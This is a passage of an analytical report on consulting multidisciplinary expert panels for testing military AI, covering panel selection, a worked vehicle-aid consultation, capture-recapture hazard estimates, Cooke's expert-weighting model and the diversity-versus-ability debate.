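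According to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI*, about 20 per cent of the audience at the 2024 session in Seoul worked mainly in testing. The others came from fields such as law, diplomacy, arms control and human rights. This audience was worth informing about testing but poorly suited to setting a test standard. It asked for concrete approaches to testing and preferred not to spend time on mathematics, which is needed to work out how many trials are enough. The five speakers came from the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, so most of the world's armed forces had no speaker from their country.

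The audience also voted on what human-centred testing is. More than half agreed that it means trying systems with operators before use. But more people rejected than accepted the statement "Human performance is measured when using AI-enabled systems". Some may have rejected it because they thought testers needn't measure human performance, and others because they thought testers should but don't. The wording allows both readings, so that result is little help in planning a test.

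A consultation can also leave out the people its conclusions are about. Participants in a one-day workshop that ARLIS held in January 2021 agreed that the greatest problem in developing military AI was neglect of the human operator, but the workshop's report describes the participants as industry professionals and academics.

### Choices that decide what the advice is worth

The Seoul vote shows how much the usefulness of expert advice depends on the question. Testers can do more with answers to a specific question, such as "Which conditions are missing from this list of 120 flights?", than with answers to a broad one, such as "Is the vehicle aid ethical?" The organisers should also tell experts which decision their advice will inform and when it will be made. Experts consulted before anyone has built a prototype can only guess at its faults, while those consulted after the flights can only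 change the wording of the report. It is better to ask twice, once before the test director fixes the plan and once after the first results.

Organisers often choose experts they already know. The organisers of the workshop in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) found their 14 participants through individual outreach and professional networks, the cybersecurity study used a convenience sample, and Richard and colleagues relied on personal relationships for their interviews. This is a quick way to find people who reply, but they tend to have read the same things as the organiser. According to the design effect, nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent experts, while nine with a correlation of 0.1 provide as much as five. These correlations are illustrative, but they show why a tenth expert from a new field can add more than a tenth engineer.

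Written criteria make selection easier to check, but they also exclude people. The Delphi survey of 272 experts required either two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI laboratory, think tank or university, or at least three substantial research contributions. That was reasonable for a survey on AI risk in general, but an army that copied the rule would exclude a sergeant with ten years of reconnaissance work and no publications. Payment also affects who can take part. The 14 security experts were unpaid, which is easier for someone whose employer covers the time than for an aid worker.

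The programme manager shouldn't choose the panel, since a critical panel could delay the programme. An independent test agency could list the fields it needs, let the programme and an outside body each nominate people, and publish the names of those who accept. Outsiders may know too little about the system, so an engineer from the programme can answer their questions without having a vote.

Secret material divides a panel into people who can see all the evidence and people who can't. The US Department of Defense's new Science, Technology and Innovation Board closed all three days of its May 2026 meeting to the public. It met to advise on whether a missile test site in the Pacific should become one of the Pentagon's main test ranges. The department's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) records that an under secretary had to determine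 in writing that secret and open material were too intertwined to separate. Outsiders could still send written statements, but they couldn't respond to evidence they hadn't seen. For a smaller consultation, organisers can give everyone an open summary, let cleared members write a secret annex, and mark which judgements depend on the annex.

The Canberra workshop is a good model for declaring an interest. Devitt had helped to design the voting platform and headed the company that held a licence to it. She told the participants, got approval from her agency, supplied the platform free and referred commercial questions to a colleague. Readers can make allowances for a declared interest, but the interest remains, so an expert who would gain directly from a particular answer should supply information and leave the judgement to others.

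Junior people are more likely to disagree with a colonel if they write down their view before the colonel speaks. Devitt and colleagues mention that in earlier uses of their platform, people low in an organisation contributed more ideas than their seniors, and quieter participants liked having the platform. The organisers of the AI security workshop had participants rate each project alone before they discussed it. People working alone can't benefit from what the others know, so the IDEA protocol has them make a second estimate after the discussion.

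Averaging experts' answers can hide disagreement. If five experts would accept a miss rate of 2 per cent and five would accept 10 per cent, the average is 6 per cent, which none of them gave. The record should show both positions and the reasons for each.

An official should also have to accept or reject each recommendation by a set date and give a reason, so that it can't simply lapse. The Defense Innovation Board named the office for developmental testing in its recommendation to improve AI testing, and the under secretary for research in the one on reliability benchmarks, but set no date for a reply in either. Officials would remain free to refuse, so advisers would not gain a veto. The main burden is the number of replies, so a panel with fifty recommendations should send only the ten most important.

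### A consultation on the vehicle aid

Suppose the army will start test flights of the vehicle aid in ten weeks, and the test director wants to know what the test plan has missed. The test agency invites eight people: a former tank commander, a reconnaissance sergeant, a camouflage specialist, an intelligence analyst, a logistics officer, a lawyer, a psychologist and a social scientist who knows the district. The invitation includes the question, the pay, the date of the decision and the name of the test director, who will respond to the advice. An aid organisation declines because it doesn't want to help a weapons programme, and the agency records the refusal. The camouflage specialist discloses consulting work for a company that sells camouflage nets.

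Each expert first works alone for half a day. Together they send in 31 concerns, which the organisers merge into 19. Five of the experts also estimate how many out of 100 enemy tanks that the platoon meets in the first month of a war will be under nets that hide their heat, which test flights can't measure. The other three don't know enough to estimate it.

At a one-day meeting, the group discovers that the answers differ so much because the analyst and the camouflage specialist had thought only of parked tanks, while the tank commander and the sergeant had included moving ones. The organisers rewrite the question to cover both. The analyst has secret figures on the enemy's stocks, so members without a clearance get a one-line summary. All five then estimate again.

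| Expert | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tank commander | 15 | 25 |
| Reconnaissance sergeant | 20 | 25 |
| Camouflage specialist | 50 | 35 |
| Intelligence analyst | 60 | 40 |
| Logistics officer | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 31 | 27 |

The average hardly changes, but the range narrows because the experts are now answering the same question. The logistics officer still thinks the enemy can't make enough nets, and the record includes this reason. The record also gives the average without the camouflage specialist (25), so readers can see that the specialist's declared interest made little difference.

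The panel then agrees on its recommendations, and the test director replies within two weeks. Four of the entries read:

| Recommendation | Dissent | Test director's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fly 32 of the 120 flights over tanks under nets | Logistics officer: 12 would be enough | Accepted |
| Add old army lorries in civilian use | None | Accepted |
| Fly over snow | None | Rejected: there will be no snow before the decision, so the operating envelope will exclude it |
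| Test 40 operators instead of 20 | Sergeant: units can't spare that many | Rejected: the army will release only 20 |

The final record also includes the invitation, the names of those who declined, the declared interests, all the separate estimates and a secret annex. The consultation has taken about two days of each expert's time, or 16 days in total.

The individual estimates matter. Suppose that on the flights the aid finds 95 per cent of uncovered tanks and 60 per cent of those under nets, and that the army requires 85 per cent overall. If 27 per cent of tanks have nets, as the panel estimates on average, the aid finds 0.73 × 95 + 0.27 × 60, or about 86 per cent, and passes. On the analyst's estimate of 40 per cent it finds 81 per cent and fails, and on the logistics officer's 10 per cent it passes easily. The aid fails if more than about 29 per cent of tanks have nets, which is very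 close to the panel's average. An officer who saw only that average would think the matter settled, but the sensible next step is to find out more about the enemy's supply of nets.

### Standards that reflect who was in the room

At the Seoul session, Manoj Harjani of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore raised the broader worry that arguments about a testing standard could become less about its content and more about who helped to develop it. Inside each country's forces, the interest group that wins will shape the practices everyone adopts. Suppose an air force and an army write a joint standard for testing systems that recognise vehicles, and the air force chairs the group. The standard might then require images taken from high altitude at midday. The army's system could pass without anyone having tried it at dusk, and the army would find it hard to pay for tests the standard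 doesn't require.

Harjani suggested anticipatory methods, such as working through possible future situations before participants settle on their positions. An army officer who has played out a night withdrawal, for example, is likely to ask for tests at dusk. But the exercise doesn't resolve later disputes over funding. At the same session, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army called for teams drawn from different functions. Such teams bring in more knowledge, though their members may still vote as their home service expects.

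Recent projects on military AI have tried other ways to include more people. The UN's disarmament research institute held five regional consultations. Afina (2026) attended all five and drew on them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. A single drafter can compare what people said in different regions, but the draft then depends on that person's judgement, so participants should be able to check it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, published a transitional document from a project called AutoPractices before the project's final toolkit, due that December. Publishing an interim version gives people who weren't invited time to object.

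A longer project can cover more disciplines, but someone has to fund it. With a grant from Australia's Department of Defence, the Australian National University led a two-and-a-half-year project in which specialists in politics, strategy and AI studied how AI might affect decisions to go to war. Readers need to know about the grant, though it doesn't show that the findings favour the department.

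None of these methods removes the participants' influence, and some of that influence is legitimate because the people who will use a standard know things that others don't. Harjani considers complete agreement between countries unrealistic and would build on the most widely accepted standards. But wide acceptance can reflect which countries could afford to attend. A standard is easier to challenge on its merits if its drafters publish a reason for every requirement. For example, an armed service that was absent could then point out that a requirement for midday images was based on flights over a desert, and ask for trials at dusk over its own forests.

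## Does advice from many disciplines improve a test?

The eight experts who advised on the vehicle aid spent 16 working days in total, and the test director changed the plan because of their advice. The army could measure four things to find out whether the changes improved the test.

| Measure | Example from the vehicle aid | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the process | Experts estimated alone before they met | A careful panel can still find nothing new |
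| New hazards or test cases | Farmers who drive old army lorries | The hazard may turn out to be harmless |
| Recommendations adopted | 32 flights over tanks under nets | A panel can propose only cheap changes |
| Failures avoided in use | Farmers' lorries that artillery doesn't shell | Nobody can observe a failure that didn't happen |

The army cares most about failures avoided, but the other three are much easier to measure. A satisfaction survey is even easier, but it is nearly useless for this purpose because the sergeant may be pleased that people listened even if the panel told the testers nothing new.

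Counts of recommendations aren't much better, because a panel can raise the count by splitting one recommendation into five. Counting only adopted recommendations can also miss influence, as when the test director rejected the recommendation to fly over snow but excluded snow from the operating envelope in response.

A concern prevents a failure only if several things go right. Suppose a panel raises 19 concerns, 30 per cent of them new to the testers. The testers turn half of the new ones into tests, one test in five reveals a fault, and the army fixes 70 per cent of those faults. The expected number of faults fixed is

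19 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.4.

If another panel raised 40 concerns but only 5 per cent were new, the same calculation would give 0.14, so the longer list would have helped about a third as much.

### Estimating what two panels have missed

The method used earlier to estimate missing doubts in an assurance case also works for hazards. Suppose two panels study the vehicle aid separately. The first finds n₁ = 24 hazards, the second finds n₂ = 20, and m = 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

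N = n₁n₂/m = (24 × 20)/12 = 40.

Together the panels have found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32, so about eight remain unseen. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Software engineers adopted it to estimate how many defects remain in a document.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Its standard error is about five, so the number of unseen hazards could be anything from none to about 16. The estimate also depends on which entries a reader treats as the same hazard. If one panel writes "operator error" and the other writes "operator misses a surrender at dusk", a strict reader may not count them as a match. With 10 matches instead of 12, the estimated total rises to 48 and the number unseen to 14.

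The method assumes that the panels find hazards independently. Panels with different training break this assumption, because each tends to find what the other overlooks. Suppose there really are 40 hazards, half technical and half legal or human:

| | Technical (20) | Legal or human (20) | All (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers find | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Lawyers and veterans find | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Both find, on average | 3.6 | 4.8 | 8.4 |

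The estimated total is now 480/8.4, or about 57. That would leave about 22 hazards unseen, when the true number is about four. Testers can correct for this by making a separate estimate for each kind of hazard, which here gives 20 for each, but each estimate then rests on only four or five matches.

The estimate is too low if some hazards are obvious and others obscure. Suppose 20 of the 40 hazards are obvious. The first panel finds all of these and four obscure ones, while the second finds 18 obvious and two obscure. On average, the panels will have 18.4 hazards in common, which gives an estimated total of about 26. They would conclude that they had found almost everything, when about 14 hazards were still undiscovered.

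In software inspections, capture-recapture usually seems to underestimate the number of remaining faults. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that this happens because real inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions. Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared several versions of the method in *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* and found that, with fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Two panels aren't the same as two inspectors, but a low estimate from two panels' lists is still a poor reason to stop looking for problems.

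### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Some expert advice is a number, such as the share of enemy tanks under nets. Organisers can check how good an expert is at giving such numbers by asking about quantities that they know and the expert doesn't, such as the share of vehicles under nets in each of ten past exercises. The expert gives a 90 per cent interval for each. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine of the ten intervals will contain the truth. The chance that four or fewer will do so is

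Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4, ≈ 0.00015,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k intervals from ten. A well-calibrated expert would therefore do this badly by chance only about 0.015 per cent of the time. Seven or fewer would happen about 7 per cent of the time, so ten questions can expose gross overconfidence but not a mild case. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

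Roger Cooke, a mathematician, devised a way to turn such answers into weights, known as the Classical Model. For each known quantity, the expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5 per cent chance of lying below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of lying below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of lying below the highest. These values mark out four ranges, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. If pₖ are these expected shares and sₖ are the actual shares over N questions, the analyst calculates

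2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least as large as the one observed. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a broad background range. Doubling this score roughly corresponds to halving the width of the 90 per cent intervals. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and analysts usually give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

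Suppose the organisers score three members of the vehicle-aid panel on ten known quantities and, for simplicity, don't apply a cut-off:

| Expert | Times the truth fell in each range | Calibration | Information | Weight | Tanks under nets, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 66% | 40 |
| Tank commander | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 33% | 25 |
| Logistics officer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | Under 1% | 10 |

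The logistics officer gave the narrowest intervals, but only four contained the true value, so the officer's estimate gets almost no weight. If each estimate is the mean of that expert's distribution, the weighted average is 35 tanks in 100, while the plain average is 25. The aid fails if more than about 29 tanks in 100 have nets, so it fails the test under the weighted average and passes under the plain one.

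The questions with known answers must be independent of one another, as test images must. If all ten come from one exercise in which nets were scarce, that single surprise may make every expert look badly calibrated. In simulations reported in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the usual score rejected up to 68 per cent of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 per cent. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The method is also "fairly demanding", according to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. An army would have to find suitable questions for lawyers as well as tank commanders.

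### How well the weights perform

Researchers can rarely check the weights against the quantities they asked experts to estimate, because nobody could measure those quantities. Instead, they use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the questions with known answers and testing them on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 professional studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions with known answers, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies.

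The weighted combinations did better because they were more informative. Their average calibration score on new questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss in calibration is small, but a test director who mainly fears a surprise might still prefer the wider intervals that equal weights produce.

Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. The simplest method, averaging the experts' middle values, had a typical error 1.65 times as large as that of the performance-weighted method. They call this a 65 per cent reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 means a reduction of about 39 per cent. Most of the gain came from combining the experts' whole distributions before taking the middle value, which reduced the error by about 32 per cent even with equal weights. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by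 only about 12 per cent. An army that can't find good questions with known answers can therefore get much of the benefit by asking experts for intervals and combining the resulting distributions with equal weights.

Cooke co-wrote both validation papers, so independent replication would be valuable. The evidence also bears only indirectly on military testing. Most of the applications that Cooke and colleagues list concern nuclear safety, disease, volcanoes and ice sheets. The studies tested how to combine numerical estimates from existing panels and did not test whether adding a lawyer or a psychologist would have helped.

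An army could score a simulated panel in the same way. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to groups of language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure.

### The diversity theorem

People who argue for mixed teams often cite a mathematical result that Hong and Page (2004) published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Their paper simulates a search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each problem solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved forward by one of these steps whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped.

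The researchers compared a group of the ten solvers that did best individually with a group of ten chosen at random. With step sizes of up to 12, the group of best solvers reached an average value of 92.6 and the random group reached 94.5. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

An accompanying theorem makes four main assumptions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
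- No solver always finds the best solution.
- Wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, some solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Hong and Page proved that, under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the best performers from a still larger pool.

Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* uses a die to show how little the theorem involves. Suppose there are six kinds of solver, kind 1 is the best, and each roll picks a solver of the kind rolled. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six kinds, which by assumption always find the best solution together. If the die is instead rolled 10,000 times and the 50 best solvers are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of kind 1, and they will get stuck wherever one copy would. The random group wins because it contains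 every kind, including the best, while the "best" group is one solver repeated 50 times, which doesn't happen with real job applicants. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as originally stated unless every solution has a different value. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that Thompson's objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, but grants that the discussion of randomness has value.

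Thompson seems right that the theorem can't justify a rule for choosing a panel. The simulation is more interesting. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, and the random group beat the group of the best solvers in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. But a solver's score on one set of random values hardly predicted its score on another (the correlation was 0.16), so the "best" solvers were mostly lucky. When the researchers made neighbouring values more alike, good solvers stayed good from one problem to the next, and the group of the best won by a small margin. Random groups won again when the researchers allowed a much wider choice of step sizes. When all members searched at once and continued from the best result, groups with three or four top performers out of nine did better than groups of all top performers or all random solvers.

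Thompson disagrees with Grim and colleagues about why random groups do well. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity score, found that they did worse than a typical random group, and concluded that randomness was what helped. Grim and colleagues built maximally diverse groups that did better than random ones. The two studies measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's scale, which counts the step sizes (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different because no number is in the same position. Grim and colleagues avoided repeating numbers in any position, so their groups had more step sizes to try. A panel of eight people with different job titles who all learned about drones from the same briefing can have the first kind of diversity without the second.

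*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that these models don't provide reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability. The models also leave out much of what makes real panels difficult. They assume that all solvers agree on which of two solutions is better, but a lawyer and an engineer may disagree about whether something is a hazard. Hong and Page themselves warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust.

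A simpler calculation is closer to the testers' problem. Suppose there are 20 technical hazards and 20 legal or human ones. An engineer finds half of the technical hazards and a tenth of the others, 12 in all. Three such engineers working independently would together find about 23 hazards. If a lawyer who finds only nine, eight of them legal or human, replaces one of the engineers, the team finds between 25 and 26, even though the lawyer alone finds fewer than an engineer does. The advantage depends on the lawyer finding different hazards, and it would disappear if the engineers already had a good list of legal ones.

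### What happened with real teams

Research on human teams is also mixed. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that empirical studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks studied. According to earlier research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more than individual ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems. Testing involves both kinds of task, so a mixed panel may be useful for estimating how many tanks will have nets, but a statistician should calculate the number of flights.

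Hazard analysis is closer to what advisers do in a test. In a brief account of its own work, the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports that it had two equivalent expert teams analyse the same industrial unit at several sites, and that 80 per cent of their findings overlapped. If the figure is right, a second team with the same expertise adds fairly little. But equivalent teams may well miss the same hazards, so the overlap doesn't show that the first team found nearly everything. A comparison with a team of different specialists would be more informative.

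The example closest to military AI is a pilot that Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran for the Pentagon's chief AI office. Participants acted as a red team, looking for weaknesses in language models that might be used to summarise clinical notes or give medical advice. According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular models. They reported over 800 findings, which Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) describes as "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

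Clinicians were a sensible choice of participants because they are well placed to notice when a summary omits a dangerous drug interaction. But the 200 participants produced 800 findings, about four each, and the announcement doesn't mention a comparison group. Without one, nobody can tell whether 200 software testers would have found 200 problems or 2,000, or how many would have been the same. The total also doesn't separate fatal errors from clumsy sentences. The organisers could have learned much more with little extra work if they had recorded each finder's profession and asked reviewers who didn't know it to remove duplicates and rate severity.

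### The case against wide consultation

Consultation takes time, and a larger panel takes more. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. A panel needn't delay a test if it works while engineers are still preparing the drone, as the vehicle-aid panel did. But following its advice uses up flights. If the advisers' special conditions take 60 of the 120 flights, the margin of error for ordinary conditions rises from about five percentage points to about eight. A test director who accepts every suggestion may have too few flights in each condition to measure any of them well.

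Critics also worry that a panel makes it unclear who is responsible. If eight experts have approved a test plan, each may assume that somebody else checked the difficult part, and the test director can blame the panel when something goes wrong. Written replies from a named person, as in the vehicle-aid consultation, make it clear who decided. They don't help much if the director is afraid to reject advice because, in an inquiry, rejecting the lawyer's advice would look worse than spending the army's money to follow it.

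Experts can also share a blind spot. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) describes a study in which 20 experts answered 16 ice-sheet questions with known answers. On one question, 18 of the 20 gave distributions that placed the true answer at about the 95th percentile or higher. Another 20 experts of the same kind would probably have made the same mistake. Advisers from other fields may not share the blind spot, but they can acquire it from the programme's briefing. Organisers can reduce this risk by having each expert list hazards before the briefing. In simulations reported in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), groups did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge stayed together, because this preserved the overall variety of ideas.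 A panel could let its lawyers and its engineers work as separate groups before they compare lists.

The most serious objection is that there is no direct proof that such advice improves a test. There seems to be no published trial that compared military AI tests with and without advice from many disciplines and counted the faults each group found. Nobody has proved that engineers do better alone either, but that doesn't justify the cost of a large panel. The case for an adviser is stronger when the adviser can name a hazard missing from the plan, as the person who knew about the farmers' lorries did. An army could start by paying for half a day of each specialist's time and extend the contracts of those who find something new.

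### A study that would settle more

Researchers could find out whether particular disciplines help by giving many teams the same flawed system. For example, they could prepare a full set of documents, data and simulations for a vehicle aid and plant 20 faults in it. One fault might be a model that the developer retrained halfway through the flights, and another a report that operators can't cancel. The researchers should take the faults from records of real failures and fix the list before they decide which disciplines to study. Otherwise they could easily bias the study towards finding lawyers useful, by planting legal faults that only a lawyer would find.

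Every team would have six people, with the same time and pay. A quarter of the teams would include only a lawyer alongside the engineers, a quarter only a psychologist, a quarter both, and a quarter neither. The researchers would assign people to teams at random within each profession. An engineer would take the lawyer's place on teams without one, so the comparison would measure the value of legal knowledge rather than of an extra person. The researchers could also estimate, less precisely, whether the two specialists add more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

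Each team would list the hazards it found. An assistant would then rewrite all the lists in the same plain style, because a phrase like "feasible precautions" would reveal that a lawyer had written the list. Scorers who didn't know which team had produced each list would count the planted faults it identified, any real faults the researchers hadn't planted, and the false alarms.

Each team would then write a test plan of up to 120 flights, and the researchers would run every plan in simulation on the flawed system. This second stage is needed because a team can list a fault and still write a plan that doesn't expose it. If a fault involves the operator, volunteers would have to take part in the simulation.

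The study needs about 17 teams with a lawyer and 17 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of three faults. This assumes that teams find ten of the 20 faults on average, with a standard deviation of three. Rounding up to 36 teams would allow equal numbers of the four types of team and require 216 people, about as many as took part in the medical pilot. Detecting a difference of one and a half faults would take roughly four times as many teams.

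Failures avoided in service are much harder to count. Even if mixed panels cut the share of programmes with serious failures from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, researchers would need nearly 200 programmes in each group to detect the difference. The Pentagon's operational test office had only 173 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal year 2025. Comparing programmes that chose to consult widely with those that didn't could also mislead, because managers may call in more experts when a system is already in trouble.

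Faults found in service can at least show where the advice or the test fell short. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor examined how complete a risk analysis was during the construction and operation of a chemical plant. An army could likewise keep every panel's dated list of hazards and compare it with the faults that troops later report. For each fault, an investigator would record whether anyone had listed it and whether the system had been tested for it. A fault that nobody had listed would be a reason to change who sits on the panel. One that was listed but never tested for would be a reason to change how the test director handles the panel's advice, and one that the system had passed a test for would be a reason to change the test.
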